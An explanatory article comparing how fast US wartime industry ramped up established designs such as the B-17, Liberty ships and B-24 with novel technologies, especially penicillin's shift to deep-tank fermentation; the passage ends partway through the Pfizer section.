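# Wartime production ramps of new technologies compared with ramps of established designs

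## What is being compared and how a production ramp is measured

A production ramp is the rise in output of a product from its first units to sustained volume. The Second World War brought several very steep ones. *Industrial Mobilization* (Cancian, Saxton and colleagues, 2020) reports that American tank output rose from 4,052 in 1941 to 29,497 in 1943, and combat aircraft output from 8,531 to 52,443. Tanks, bombers and Liberty ships (standard cargo vessels) relied largely on principles that engineers had understood for years. Other products reached volume while people were still inventing them, including penicillin, microwave radar, jet engines, Germany's V-2 ballistic missile, fluid catalytic cracking (a way of refining oil into components of high-octane aviation fuel), and the uranium and plutonium plants of the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme.

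If wartime factories could multiply their output of known designs within a few years, could they do the same for technologies that did not yet fully work? Answering this requires separating invention delay, the time a ramp loses because somebody still has to find something out, from the time any ramp needs for buildings, machine tools, materials and training.

Forecasters now use these ramps to judge how fast industry could grow under advanced AI. For example, *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) includes American fighters, tanks and synthetic rubber among its reference cases. It considers only existing types of robot and assumes ordinary human engineers and managers, which leaves open how far the wartime figures apply to new machines or to factories run by AI.

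### Where the novelty lies

A novel technology is a product or process whose working principle nobody had used in volume production before the order to ramp up. An established design uses known principles and manufacturing methods, even if the model is recent. Most wartime products fall somewhere between the two, because novelty can lie in the principle, the design, the manufacturing process or the material.

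The B-17 heavy bomber belongs near the established end because aircraft makers already knew how to work aluminium and assemble airframes, though its design was new. Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences* describes it as the first four-engined, all-metal, midwing monoplane. Penicillin sits further along. Alexander Fleming had discovered the substance in 1928, but industry lacked a way to grow the mould in deep tanks instead of shallow bottles. Much of the trouble with the jet engine lay in the material, since turbine blades had to keep their strength at temperatures that ruined ordinary steels. The plutonium reactors are at the far end. They relied on a controlled nuclear chain reaction, which nobody had achieved until December 1942.

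The established designs also involved some novelty. Liberty ships had a conservative design, but their yards relied on welding and prefabrication to a degree that was new to shipbuilding. Cancian and colleagues note that by mid-1940 manufacturers had built only four of the 19 major aircraft models that the United States used in the war, and that going from a design to quantity production took roughly two years. Any extra delay in the novel cases should therefore be measured beyond the about two years that ordinary development and tooling took.

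### Five dates for every case

Five milestones make the cases comparable. The table sets them out for the B-17 at Boeing's main plant in Seattle, with dates from Mishina.

| Milestone | What it marks | B-17 | Months from decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | A working example exists | July 1935, prototype (Model 299) | −60 |
| Production decision | An authority commits money and priority to volume production | July 1940, letter of intent for 512 aircraft | 0 |
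| First production unit | The first item or batch of the version meant for volume | September 1941, five aircraft | 14 |
| First sustained volume | Output reaches a stated level and holds | July 1942, 100 a month | 24 |
| Peak output | The highest rate of the war | March 1944, 362 a month | 44 |

Time to volume is the time from the production decision to a stated level of sustained output. The B-17, for example, took 24 months to reach 100 aircraft a month. Output has to be measured in units that suit the product, such as doses for penicillin, barrels for aviation fuel, and grams or kilograms for plutonium.

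The time to volume depends heavily on what happened in the five years before the decision. The only Model 299 crashed and burned on its first official test flight, and the Army gave the main contract to a twin-engined Douglas aircraft. Boeing received a small order for thirteen test machines. Critics in Congress thought the bomber too large and too expensive, but Boeing kept improving it, and its cruising speed and altitude rose with each version up to the B-17D. Much of the engineering was therefore done by July 1940. If the Army had ordered 512 aircraft in 1935, that work would have counted toward the time to volume. An established design ramps quickly partly because its development takes place before the measured period begins, which helps explain why writers dispute the start dates.

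Peak output may not show the most a factory could have produced. In April 1944, the month after the B-17's peak, Boeing began to convert the Seattle plant to the larger B-29. The peak of 362 B-17s a month therefore reflects when the customer wanted a different aircraft, and the factory might have gone higher.

Three practices recur in the cases, and all three concern the order in which people invent, build and produce.

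Concurrency means building factories or starting production before development is finished. For example, the Army ordered the B-29 in quantity in 1941, more than a year before the first one flew. Concurrency saves time when the design works, but the factories and tooling are wasted if it doesn't.

A design freeze is the point after which a design stays fixed, so that tools and work methods can settle. Boeing froze the basic B-17 design at the E model, after building 134 aircraft of earlier versions, and then made 6,847 of the frozen type. Improvements continued after the freeze. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) reports that manufacturers mass-produced aircraft to a fixed design and sent them to separate modification centres, which fitted the weapons, the part most likely to change. Changes that reached the assembly line disrupted production,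 and Ford gave them as one reason for the slow start of its B-24 bomber plant at Willow Run, near Detroit.

A pilot plant runs a process on a small scale to expose problems before the full plant starts. The Manhattan Project's reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made the first gram quantities of plutonium while crews were already building the full-size reactors at Hanford, Washington.

### How costs fall with experience

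In 1936 T. P. Wright, director of engineering at the Curtiss-Wright aircraft company, published graphs of what happened to the cost of an aeroplane as a factory made more of them. On logarithmic scales the points fell close to a straight line. The relation now carries his name:

c = c₀ × Z^(−b)

Here c is the cost of a unit, in money or labour hours, c₀ is the cost of the first unit, Z is cumulative output (every unit so far, including this one), and b measures how steeply costs fall. Any doubling of Z multiplies the unit cost by 2^(−b). The percentage fall with each doubling, 1 − 2^(−b), is the learning rate. *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) gives the same definitions, and *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) applies the formula to fusion power plants, which are not yet in series production.

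When b = 0.32, 2^(−0.32) is about 0.80, so the learning rate is about 20 per cent. If the first unit takes 100,000 hours of labour, the second takes about 80,000, the fourth about 64,000 and the eighth about 51,000. After ten doublings, unit 1,024 takes about 11,000.

Those values are realistic for the war. Lafond and colleagues gathered 152 series of labour hours for American aircraft, ships and vehicles and found b close to 0.33, or 20 per cent per doubling, with experience as the only explanatory variable. Mishina's estimate for the B-17 is higher, at 0.472, or 27.9 per cent. Boeing's direct labour fell from 142,837 hours per airframe in September 1941 to 15,316 in August 1944. The price the government paid fell by only about two fifths, from $242,200 for the first B-17E to $144,824 for the final B-17G, partly because materials made up most of an aircraft's cost and partly because the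 later aircraft was better. Learning rates in labour hours are therefore not directly comparable with learning rates in dollars.

The formula also doesn't show why costs fall. During a ramp, cumulative output and monthly output both rise over time, and Mishina points out that statistics alone can rarely separate the effect of practice from the effect of scale. Wartime data help somewhat because production of many items rose and then fell. Lafond and colleagues use this pattern to attribute about half of the decline in costs to accumulated experience and about half to a general trend over time that did not depend on how many units a factory had made.

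When new products are compared with old ones, the starting value of Z is the quantity most likely to mislead. A product with 1,000 units already built needs another 1,000 to achieve one doubling, while a brand-new product goes through about ten doublings in its first 1,000 units. If both have a learning rate of 20 per cent, the cost of the first falls by a fifth and the cost of the second by almost nine tenths. The new product seems to improve much faster only because it started from zero. Lafond and colleagues had to estimate earlier experience for each class of product. They estimated that about 60,000 aircraft were built before the war and 300,000 during it, so they assigned every model prior experience equal to 20 per cent of its wartime total. For the P-61 night fighter, with 680 built, that meant 136 assumed earlier units. This method is rough, and other assumptions about prior experience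 often attributed more of the fall in cost to the general trend over time.

### How fast output grows

Historians often report growth as an annual multiple. If the rate of output grows by a factor of m each year, it doubles every 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln m months, where ln is the natural logarithm. Denain and Rivière report that American fighter production grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the wartime surge in demand and 2.8 a year after it. Its doubling time fell from about 37 months to about 8.

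A single doubling time implies a constant growth rate, but real ramps slow down. Mishina's monthly figures for the B-17 show this over three ten-month periods. From September 1941 to July 1942, output rose from 5 to 100 a month, doubling every 2.3 months. The next doubling, to 200 a month, took ten months. In the last ten months, output did not quite double, reaching its peak of 362 a month. An accurate doubling time can therefore make Boeing's ramp look fast or slow, depending on the period chosen.

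A low starting point also makes new products appear to ramp faster. Cancian and colleagues list 800 radar sets for 1941 and 11,500 for 1943, a fourteenfold rise, while tank production rose sevenfold. By this measure the newer technology ramped faster, but it started from a small base, and a radar set could be anything from a compact airborne unit to a large ground station. A doubling time means little without the starting level, the period and the unit of output.

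### Orders, money and scarce materials

In the United States, the president and the military chiefs decided what the forces needed, and the War and Navy Departments placed the contracts. The War Production Board, which Roosevelt created on 16 January 1942 under Donald Nelson, a former Sears executive, had the authority to direct the whole effort, but Nelson left procurement to the services. According to *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* (Gropman, 1996), the board's real power over industry came from its control of raw materials. Britain, by contrast, put civilians in charge of munitions procurement.

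The government also paid for most of the new plant. Gerald T. White puts wartime spending on industrial facilities at about $25 billion, two thirds of it financed directly by the government, compared with about a tenth in 1917–1919. Time's wartime article *Who Owns the U.S. War Plant?* put the government's share at about 85 per cent, ranging from 41 per cent in petroleum to 99.6 per cent in explosives. The two counts probably cover different sets of plants, but by either one private firms paid for less than half. A common arrangement was the government-owned, contractor-operated plant, which the government paid for and a company built and ran. DuPont signed the first such contract, for smokeless powder, in July 1940, and Chrysler signed one for a tank arsenal in August.

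Contracts shifted risk in the same way. The government preferred a fixed price where costs were well known, but for new products it reimbursed the firm's costs and added a fixed fee, most often 5 per cent by Gropman's account. These contracts gave companies little reason to economise, but let them take on unfinished products without risking their own capital on the outcome. By March 1942 the board's criteria for placing contracts put speed of delivery first and no longer included price.

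Metal, machine tools and labour usually limited production more than money did, and a novel project had to compete for them with everything else. *General Priorities Program*, part of the Manhattan Project's official history, lists the instruments used to allocate them. Each project had a priority rating, which it put on its purchase orders so that suppliers knew whose order to fill first. Separate "urgency standings" governed machine tools. Directives ranked above both and overrode other production instructions.

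Ratings ranked orders without increasing the supply of steel, and the services asked for more than industry could make. Gropman describes locomotive works that switched to tanks when locomotives were needed more. The remedy was the Controlled Materials Plan, which went into partial operation in April 1943 and full operation in July. The War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) named carbon steel, alloy steel, copper and aluminium as controlled materials. Subcontractors first drew up a bill of materials, a list of how much of each metal one unit of their product required. Prime contractors added these to their own and sent the totals to a claimant agency such as the War Department or the Maritime Commission; the U.S. Naval Institute (1943) counted fourteen of these agencies. The board compared total claims with expected supply and gave each agency a quarterly allotment, which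 then passed back down the same chain to the firms that needed the metal.

Before 1943, a slow ramp may reflect low priority for materials as much as a lack of knowledge. The plan itself probably suited settled designs best, because a bill of materials requires a parts list. Boeing could supply one for the B-17, but engineers still testing a process had to guess how much metal they needed. If they guessed too low, they could run short until the next quarter unless they obtained a directive.

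## Ships, bombers and tanks built to established designs

Boeing took 24 months to raise B-17 production to 100 aircraft a month in a plant it already had. This section compares that pace with the ramps for Liberty ships, Ford's B-24 bombers and American tanks, including cases where the builder first had to put up a factory. None of these designs required a new discovery, so their ramp times are the baseline for measuring invention delay.

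### Liberty ships

The Liberty ship descended from the British tramp, a plain cargo ship that carries whatever freight is available. During the Depression, British builders tested model hulls in tanks to find a shape that could make 9 to 12 knots on little coal. Bourneuf (1990), in *Workhorse of the Fleet*, traces the wartime design to one tramp, the Dorington Court, from the Sunderland yard of J. L. Thompson & Sons. Its triple-expansion engine, which passes the same steam through successively larger cylinders, was a type dating from about 1880. American engineers thought such machinery archaic, but in 1940 it allowed yards to build slow ships in large numbers without upsetting the Navy's priorities.

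A British mission came to New York in the autumn of 1940 to order 60 ships and found too few building berths for them. On 20 December it signed contracts for the ships and for two new yards, at Richmond, California, and South Portland, Maine. Eight days later Roosevelt authorised facilities to build 200 similar ships for the United States. Admiral Land, the chairman of the Maritime Commission, had written in November that the United States was not interested in the British type, and changed his mind only in December.

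Even this conservative design needed considerable engineering. British yards left many details to the workshop and made about 30 per cent as many drawings as American ones. The engine plans did not give the clearance between crankshaft and bearings, and American draughtsmen had to expand about 80 working plans into about 550. The American yards also replaced most of the rivets with welds, which shrink as they cool, so a hull could sag by an inch or two. At Richmond, the sun's heat distorted the steel enough that crews took the final sighting for the propeller shaft between midnight and 2 a.m. Nobody had yet built a ship to these exact plans. The first American one, the Ocean Vanguard, was launched on 16 August 1941, a week before its British parent ship.

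Richmond delivered the Ocean Vanguard on 27 October, ten months after the contract and 196 days after laying the keel. The yard finished its 30-ship share in July 1942. Many more yards built the American version, the Liberty ship, and building times kept falling. A wartime report in Time put the standard time from keel to delivery at 105 days, and the time at yards under the contractor Henry Kaiser at 86 days and later 74. Naval Gazing's *Liberty Ships Part 3* (2021) puts the average at 41 to 42 days by the last third of 1943, total production at 2,708 ships, and average output for 1943 at 3.4 ships a day.

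The fall from 196 days to 42 exaggerates the gain, because much of the work moved to a point before the keel was laid. Traditional yards riveted a ship together piece by piece on the slip. The Liberty yards welded sections of up to 45 tons in workshops and then lifted them into place, so that workers had assembled about 80 per cent of the steel before the official clock started. From the start of assembly, a typical ship took about 85 days: 35 in fabrication, 40 on the slip and 10 for fitting out. Still, berths were the usual bottleneck, and time on the slip fell by 80 per cent between a yard's first batch of ships and its tenth. (The famous Robert E. Peary, launched less than five days after keel-laying, was a publicity exercise.)

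The programme also relied on welding, which was not yet fully developed. Several ships cracked badly, and two Liberty ships sank after structural failures in heavy weather. Small design changes largely fixed the problem, and output kept rising.

### The B-24 at Willow Run

Consolidated Aircraft of San Diego first flew the B-24 in December 1939 and had the bomber in production by 1941. By late 1940 the Army wanted more B-24s than Consolidated could make. According to "Expansion of Aircraft Production", a chapter of the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the first plan was for Ford to supply 100 "knock-down" sets of parts a month for other companies to assemble. After Roosevelt accepted a goal of 500 four-engined bombers a month in May 1941, planners enlarged the Ford plant by about 200 per cent, to turn out 150 sets and 200 finished aircraft a month.

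Ford broke ground at Willow Run on 18 April 1941, five weeks after its first contract, according to the Ann Arbor District Library. The Washtenaw Voice's *Ypsilanti’s oldest claim to fame* puts the first complete aircraft within 14 months of the groundbreaking, or by June 1942. The Henry Ford's *6,000th B-24 Bomber at Ford Motor Company Willow Run Plant* dates the rate of one bomber every 63 minutes to March 1944. Ford therefore needed about 15 months from contract to first aircraft, and about 21 more to reach that rate.

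The peak monthly output is less certain. The Henry Ford's *Henry Ford at Willow Run Bomber Plant Construction Site, 1941* gives 650 aircraft a month by the end of 1944, which looks too high. The same museum counts 2,685 aircraft between the 6,000th, in September 1944, and the end of production in May 1945, an average of little more than 300 a month. At one aircraft every 63 minutes, two nine-hour shifts would produce about 17 a day, or some 430 in a month of 25 working days. The figure of 650 may be based on the line running day and night.

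Ford was slow partly because of how it chose to build the aircraft. Aircraft makers then cut parts in small lots, and skilled mechanics adjusted them during assembly. Ford wanted to stamp identical parts with hard steel dies, as it did for cars. Its engineers divided the B-24 into 69 major subassemblies, as Sherman reports, and needed more than 30,000 dies, as many as for eight or nine car model changes. Steel dies are fast and accurate, but a design change can make them useless. The Army issued eight sets of changes to the B-24 between September 1940 and December 1941, while Ford was still planning the plant and its parts, and later changes sometimes stopped the line. The site also caused problems. It was far from Detroit's car workers and had little housing nearby, according to the Encyclopedia of Detroit.

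Ford's heavy tooling at Willow Run delayed production but eventually allowed higher output. By June 1942, when the plant had barely produced its first bomber, the Army had already accepted 500 B-24s. In 1944, however, Willow Run turned out 92.6 million pounds of airframes, against 67 million at Consolidated's San Diego plant and about 175 million in all of Germany, according to *The Production Record*, another chapter of the official history. The delay was a reasonable trade for higher output because the war lasted until 1945, but it would have been a poor one if the war had ended in 1943.

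### Tanks, armoured cars and engines from car plants

American tank output averaged about 340 a month in 1941 and about 2,460 a month in 1943. Tanks reached several hundred a month within about a year and a half of Chrysler's arsenal contract of August 1940. Production of a simpler vehicle could rise faster. Ford's M-20 armoured car entered production in May 1943 and reached its peak of 400 a month by September, according to data from Lafond and colleagues. Ford already had a trained wartime workforce by then, so those four months are better evidence of how fast an experienced manufacturer could raise output than of how fast an inexperienced one could.

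Car makers did some of their most useful aviation work on engines, which were compact, had many precisely cut metal parts, and were much closer than airframes to what they already made. In 1940 Packard agreed to build the British Rolls-Royce Merlin, redrew the design to American standards, and began production in 1941. Buick, Chevrolet and Ford made about 192,000 engines under licence from Pratt & Whitney during the war, compared with 130,000 from Pratt & Whitney's own plants. Pratt & Whitney's rival Wright relied more on its own branch factories and fell behind from 1942.

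Conversion could have started sooner. Before Pearl Harbor the government had used only a fraction of the car industry's capacity, for reasons unrelated to technical knowledge. Car makers were reluctant to give up a good civilian market, and aircraft companies did not want new competitors. Henry Ford refused to make Merlin engines because some would go to Britain.

### From decision to volume

When a design is established, most of the time between deciding to build it and producing it in volume goes into setting up production. The steps in doing so overlap, but a delay in one can delay the others.

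The first step was signing contracts, and disputes over their terms delayed aircraft orders through the summer of 1940. Seven weeks after Congress voted $400 million for 4,000 aircraft, the War Department had signed contracts for only 33. Manufacturers objected to a new limit on profits and wanted to write off wartime plant against tax over five years instead of sixteen or more. Congress met most of their demands in early October. Meanwhile, the War Department had saved some time by letting companies buy tools and materials before final contracts were signed.

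Builders could put up a factory's shell quickly, but none of the new combat-aircraft plants authorised after June 1940 had delivered an aircraft by Pearl Harbor, and none reached full production before 1943. In the first year of the war, aircraft production relied mainly on extensions to existing plants, which already had the managers, foremen and suppliers that a new plant in a distant state had to find.

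The building then needs machine tools to cut and shape metal, and jigs and fixtures to hold parts in position so that workers with little training can drill or rivet them accurately. The jigs, dies, tools and materials for the 1940 expansion cost more than the new buildings. Martin's bomber plant at Omaha was supposed to have all its machine tools by January 1942 but had only half. By the end of 1942 the aircraft industry was largely equipped.

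Suppliers have to expand along with prime contractors, because an airframe is useless without engines, propellers or landing gear. Two companies made nearly all of America's landing-gear shock absorbers in 1940, and officials had to press them to accept new producers. Prime contractors also moved some of their own work to feeder plants. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2023) found that aircraft plants already near capacity shifted about 10 per cent of their production hours this way in the six months after a rise in demand, while plants with slack did not.

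Building up the workforce took longest. The five leading airframe companies averaged 3,500 employees at the end of 1938 and more than 100,000 at the end of 1943. So many workers left that in 1942 manufacturers had to hire 2,100 people for every 1,000 they added to their payrolls. Production lines let companies use beginners, but beginners needed supervisors, and the companies had few to spare. In March 1943 Charles E. Wilson, the chairman of the Aircraft Production Board, blamed late deliveries mainly on bad management, while the Army Air Forces blamed shortages of materials. Both explanations were probably right for some plants. Floor space was no longer the limit at four large new bomber plants, which were running at a fifth of capacity or less in December 1942.

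A known design did not guarantee success. Higgins Aircraft spent more than $23 million of government money on a New Orleans plant to build the C-46 transport, which Curtiss was already making in quantity. Higgins produced only two of the aircraft before the war ended.

### Keeping the line moving while the aircraft changed

Manufacturers asked the government early on to freeze its designs, as car makers froze theirs for a model year. The Air Corps liked the idea but could not keep designs fixed, because crews in the desert wanted protection against sand, crews in the Arctic wanted protection against cold, and almost everyone wanted more armour, guns or fuel. Radar and radio equipment changed even faster.

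The solution was to make such changes at modification centres instead of on the production line. The centres fitted each aircraft for a particular theatre of war. The first opened at Cheyenne, Wyoming, in late January 1942, and twelve were working by July. There were eventually 28 in total, though they never all operated at the same time. The Army had hoped that aircraft companies would run the centres, but those companies were too busy, so it turned to the airlines, which had maintenance shops and mechanics. At their peak the centres employed more than 45,000 people.

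Modifying aircraft after they left the assembly line could take a lot of labor. Warbirds and Airshows' *WWII Aircraft Manufacturing* states that an aircraft often needed as many hours of modification as of original manufacture. That seems too high for a typical case, since the official history gives a range from a dozen hours to many hundred, compared with well over 10,000 hours to build a heavy bomber. But even a small job occupied hangar space and skilled mechanics, and delayed the aircraft's arrival at the front. In 1943 the Army tried to limit the work to two standard sets of changes, one for Europe and one for the war against Japan, but demands still varied too much. It waited until the summer of 1944, when output was comfortably ahead of need, to risk putting more of the changes back into the assembly line.

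Shipyards did the same on a smaller scale. They sometimes completed a Liberty ship with the wrong doors and sent it straight to a repair yard for new ones, because replacing the doors on the building slip would have delayed the ships after it.

### The B-29, a known kind of aircraft with an immature engine

The B-29 had four piston engines and an aluminium airframe, like the B-17, but it stretched most of what engineers knew. It weighed twice as much, had a pressurised cabin and remotely controlled guns, and depended on a new engine, the Wright R-3350, with almost double the power of the B-17's. When the prototype flew in September 1942, the Army's contracts already covered 1,644 aircraft (The Army Air Forces in World War II, *AAF Aircraft of World War II*). Running development and production concurrently on this scale tied up scarce materials as well as money, since one B-29 airframe took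 as much material by weight as eleven P-51 fighters.

The engines failed or caught fire repeatedly during the autumn tests. On 18 February 1943 a fire spread into the wing of the second prototype, which crashed into a meat-packing plant in Seattle, killing the test pilot Edmund Allen, his crew and about twenty people on the ground. According to Ortensie's *FLASHBACK*, investigators found defective engines and poor quality control at their manufacturer. Boeing nevertheless delivered the first seven production aircraft in July 1943, and by January 1944 the lines had produced 97, of which 16 were fit for service.

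The rest were waiting for parts, repairs and modifications. When General Arnold, the head of the Army Air Forces, visited Kansas in March 1944, he found nobody who could tell him where the missing equipment was. He put another general in charge and ordered suppliers to drop other work. The effort became known as the Battle of Kansas, and about 150 aircraft had left for India by the end of April. Five crashed near Karachi within two days because high temperatures made their engines fail. B-29s had crashed 29 times by May 1944, and engine-system failures directly caused 14 of those crashes. Engineers traced many of the failures to flaws in the metal of the valves and to loose valve seats, and partly blamed the pressure on the contractor to meet its delivery dates.

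None of this appears in the ordinary production figures. The Army accepted its 500th B-29 in July 1944, four years after design began. The B-24 and the A-26 each took three and three quarter years to reach the same point. The A-26 was a twin-engined bomber with a proven type of engine, but Douglas produced it so slowly that Arnold complained he wanted it "for use in this war and not for the next war". Measured by accepted aircraft, the immature engine barely delayed the B-29. The delay shows up only in the number of B-29s that could fly and fight, and the first raid on Japan's home islands came in June 1944, eleven months after the first delivery. Usable output is therefore a much better measure than units delivered for unfinished technologies.

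The B-29's record was not assured either. The Army had ordered the Consolidated B-32 in case the B-29 failed, and prototypes of both first flew in the same month. The B-32 needed a redesign, and the Army had accepted 13 by the end of 1944.

### How long established designs took

| Milestone | Ocean and Liberty ships | B-24 at Willow Run | B-29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | Prewar British tramps | December 1939 | September 1942 |
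| Production decision | December 1940 | March 1941 | 1941 |
| First production unit | October 1941 | By June 1942 | July 1943 |
| First sustained volume | July 1942, Richmond yard completes 30 ships in nine months | March 1944, one every 63 minutes | July 1944, 500th aircraft |
| Peak output | 1943, about 100 a month | 1944, about one an hour | About 250 a month on average from August 1944 to August 1945 |

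The ramp was fairly predictable after the first production aircraft. *The Production Record* gives dates for nine established models, excluding the B-17 and the A-20, whose early dates are incomplete or unusual. These nine took between 6 months (the P-40 fighter) and 19 months (the P-38) to go from the first production aircraft to the 500th, with a median of 13. The B-29 took 12. Most of the differences between aircraft arose earlier, in design, testing and factory preparation.

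Established designs took about two years from the production decision to reach volume if the product was simple or the plant already existed. The B-17 took 24 months, and Allied shipbuilding exceeded losses every month from December 1942, 24 months after the first American contracts. A complicated aircraft in a new factory took about three years. These figures somewhat understate the time American industry needed, because British and French orders in 1939 and 1940 had already paid for new plant and may have brought peak aircraft production forward by as much as a year. With that allowance, penicillin, radar and the other inventions can be judged against these two- and three-year ramps.

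## Penicillin and the move to deep-tank fermentation

In 1940 penicillin could cure infected mice, but nobody could make enough of it to treat more than a few people. Unlike the builders of Liberty ships and B-24s, penicillin makers had to learn a new way to grow the mold that produces the drug before they could build factories.

### From Fleming's dish to the War Production Board

In September 1928 Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist at St Mary's Hospital in London, found a culture dish on which a mould had cleared the bacteria around it. His assistants could not purify the active substance, penicillin, which was very unstable, and a later attempt by the biochemist Harold Raistrick also failed. According to the American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin*, penicillin's main use at this stage seemed to be separating different bacteria in mixed cultures.

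Howard Florey, Ernst Chain and their colleagues at Oxford began serious work on penicillin in 1939. On 25 May 1940 Florey infected eight mice with streptococci and gave penicillin to four of them. By early the next morning the untreated mice were dead and the treated mice were alive. But a person weighs about 3,000 times as much as a mouse, and the experiments and first trials required up to 500 litres of mould broth a week. The team grew the mould in baths, bedpans, milk churns and food tins. Its first infected patient, a policeman named Albert Alexander, began to recover in February 1941. Then the penicillin ran out, even though the team had recovered some from his urine, and he died in March.

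British chemical firms were busy with war work, so Florey and the biochemist Norman Heatley flew to the United States in June 1941. On 14 July they reached the Northern Regional Research Laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, where the Department of Agriculture studied fermentation. Work began the next day, according to the Agricultural Research Service's *Penicillin*. Robert Coghill, head of the fermentation division, suggested almost at once that large vessels might be the key to production.

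The drug companies were harder to persuade. Alfred Newton Richards, chairman of the government's Committee on Medical Research, brought together their research directors in October 1941 and the heads of four firms ten days after Pearl Harbor. George Merck had doubted that existing methods could produce enough penicillin. After hearing Coghill's latest results, he said industry could make the kilogram Florey wanted if his own laboratories could confirm the results.

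By June 1942 the penicillin programme had treated only eleven patients. Doctors needed more penicillin to show that it worked, but companies wanted better proof before building large plants. The first report on 100 American patients came in January 1943, and the Oxford team published results for 187 patients in March.

The War Production Board then took charge of expansion. It investigated more than 175 companies, chose 21, and put the whole American supply under allocation on 16 July 1943. BusinessWeek's *Push for Penicillin* (1943) reported that new penicillin plants had a top priority rating by September. The country could then treat only a few hundred cases a week.

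| Milestone | Penicillin in the United States | Months from December 1941 | Months from July 1943 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | May 1940, mice at Oxford | −19 | −38 |
| Production decision, early date | December 1941, companies agree to make trial quantities | 0 | −19 |
| Production decision, late date | July 1943, the board controls supply and expansion | 19 | 0 |
| First production unit | March 1944, first large deep-tank plant | 27 | 8 |
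| First sustained volume | May 1944, 100 billion units a month | 29 | 10 |
| Peak output | About July 1945 | 43 | 24 |

The 1943 date fits the definition of a production decision better than the December 1941 date, because no authority gave volume production priority until 1943. Counting from the 1943 date, penicillin took 10 months to reach volume production, compared with 24 for the B-17. Counting from December 1941, penicillin took 29 months. Researchers did much of the inventing in the 19 months between the two dates.

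### Why surface culture could not scale

Penicillium mould needs air, so in still liquid it grows as a mat on the surface and releases penicillin into the broth below. Output therefore depends mainly on surface area. Making ten times as much penicillin requires about ten times as many shallow vessels, and workers have to sterilise, fill, seed and empty every one.

Because yields were low, producers needed an enormous number of vessels. Chemists measured penicillin in Oxford units, which express its strength against bacteria. Pure crystalline penicillin has 1,667 units per milligram (Welch, *Certification of Antibiotics*, 1956). A good surface culture at Peoria gave about 20 units per millilitre of broth. Time's *Penicillin Production*, from June 1944, put the dose for a severe case of blood poisoning at a million units. At the Peoria yield, one such patient needed about 50 litres of broth,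 and sometimes 150 litres, because purification could lose two thirds of the drug.

Manufacturers used bottles anyway, because the method worked. The Connaught Laboratories in Toronto filled 8,000 square feet with 200,000 of them. Boots, the British chemist, grew the mould in milk bottles, each holding a few centimetres of liquid, according to its former research director, Gordon Hobday, in *Pfizer's penicillin pioneers* (Flavell-While, 2010). Until May 1943 American firms also made almost all their penicillin in shallow vessels. Small vessels had the advantage that contamination in one spoiled very little.

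### How a deep tank works

In a deep tank the mould grows throughout the liquid, so output depends on volume. Operators sterilise a sugary broth, seed it with mould, and have to supply the air that the mould would otherwise get at the surface.

In deep-tank fermentation, producers bubbled sterile air through the broth and stirred it to spread the oxygen. The stirring had to be gentle because the mould forms a network of fine threads, the mycelium, and stops producing penicillin if these break. The air also made broth containing corn steep liquor, the best nutrient, foam badly. The drug company Squibb solved this by adding an anti-foaming agent, glyceryl monoricinoleate. The tanks also needed new cooling systems because the mould did best at about 24°C.

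Contamination was the worst danger. Bacteria thrive in the same broth as the mold, and any that got in could destroy all the penicillin within three hours. In a tank, this meant losing thousands of gallons at once.

Extracting penicillin was almost as difficult as growing it. According to Time, the broth contained only 0.002 to 0.006 per cent penicillin, so manufacturers had to concentrate the drug about 17,000 to 50,000 times without letting it break down. At Oxford, Heatley had moved the penicillin from the broth into a solvent, amyl acetate, and then back into water. Manufacturers worked at low temperatures to protect the drug, and eventually got the best results by freeze-drying it under vacuum.

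Producers also had to know how much penicillin they had made. Heatley's cup-plate test, which he brought to Merck, became the standard way to measure the drug's strength. From September 1943, the Food and Drug Administration tested every American lot for potency, sterility, toxicity and other properties. At first, six technicians did this work with improvised apparatus.

### Corn steep liquor, better moulds and submerged growth

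Andrew Moyer at Peoria made the first improvement within weeks of Heatley's arrival, raising the yield by feeding the mould lactose instead of sucrose. He then added corn steep liquor, a by-product of making cornstarch, and the yield rose tenfold. The laboratory was looking for uses for the liquor and tried it in nearly all its fermentation work, so the advance took little time and depended partly on Florey and Heatley having gone to Peoria for help.

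Finding a better mould took longer. Florey's strain made only traces of penicillin when submerged. Charles Thom, the Department of Agriculture's leading expert on moulds, had about 1,000 *Penicillium* strains in his collection, and only one other produced the drug, according to *The Discovery of Penicillin*. Kenneth Raper's group at Peoria screened strains for one that would grow well in a tank, and the Army's Air Transport Command helped collect moulds from abroad. Good ones came from Chongqing, Bombay and Cape Town, but the best came in 1943 from a mouldy cantaloupe in a Peoria fruit market. Researchers at the Carnegie Institution exposed the cantaloupe strain to X-rays and obtained a mutant, X-1612, that produced twice as much penicillin. A group at the University of Wisconsin treated X-1612 with ultraviolet light and obtained an even better strain, Q-176. Q-176 mostly made a less useful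 form of penicillin until chemists added phenylacetic acid to the broth.

At first, submerged growth lowered the yield per millilitre. Raper's early attempts gave three or four units, compared with 20 from surface growth. Tanks were still worth pursuing because they held far more broth, needed much less labour and cut the shortest growing cycle from six days to three.

| Mould and method | Units per millilitre |
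|---|---|
| Surface culture before corn steep liquor | About 2 |
| Surface culture with corn steep liquor | About 20 |
| First submerged cultures at Peoria | 3–4 |
| Manufacturers' broth, June 1944 | About 33–100 |
| Melon strain | About 250 |
| X-1612, after X-rays | About 500 |
| Q-176, after ultraviolet light | Up to about 920 |

The first figure is calculated from the tenfold gain, and the last four are converted from weights at 1,667 units per milligram. The strain figures are good results under favourable conditions. Gordon, Grenfell and colleagues, in *Methods of Penicillin Production in Submerged Culture on a Pilot-Plant Scale*, reported 400 to 500 units from X-1612 and Q-176 in a 50-gallon vessel in London, about half of Q-176's best.

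In June 1944, manufacturers' broth still contained much less penicillin than the melon strain could produce. The mutants therefore contributed little to the supply for the Normandy landings, although they probably mattered a great deal in 1945 and after.

### Pfizer's Brooklyn plant

Pfizer was then a small New York company that made chemicals for food and drink. In 1919 it had begun making citric acid by feeding sugar to another mould, *Aspergillus niger*, because the First World War had disrupted supplies of Italian lemons. It used shallow vessels at first. Jasper Kane, who had joined the project as a laboratory assistant, and the biochemist Alexander Finlay later worked out how to grow mould in deep tanks by bubbling in air and stirring.

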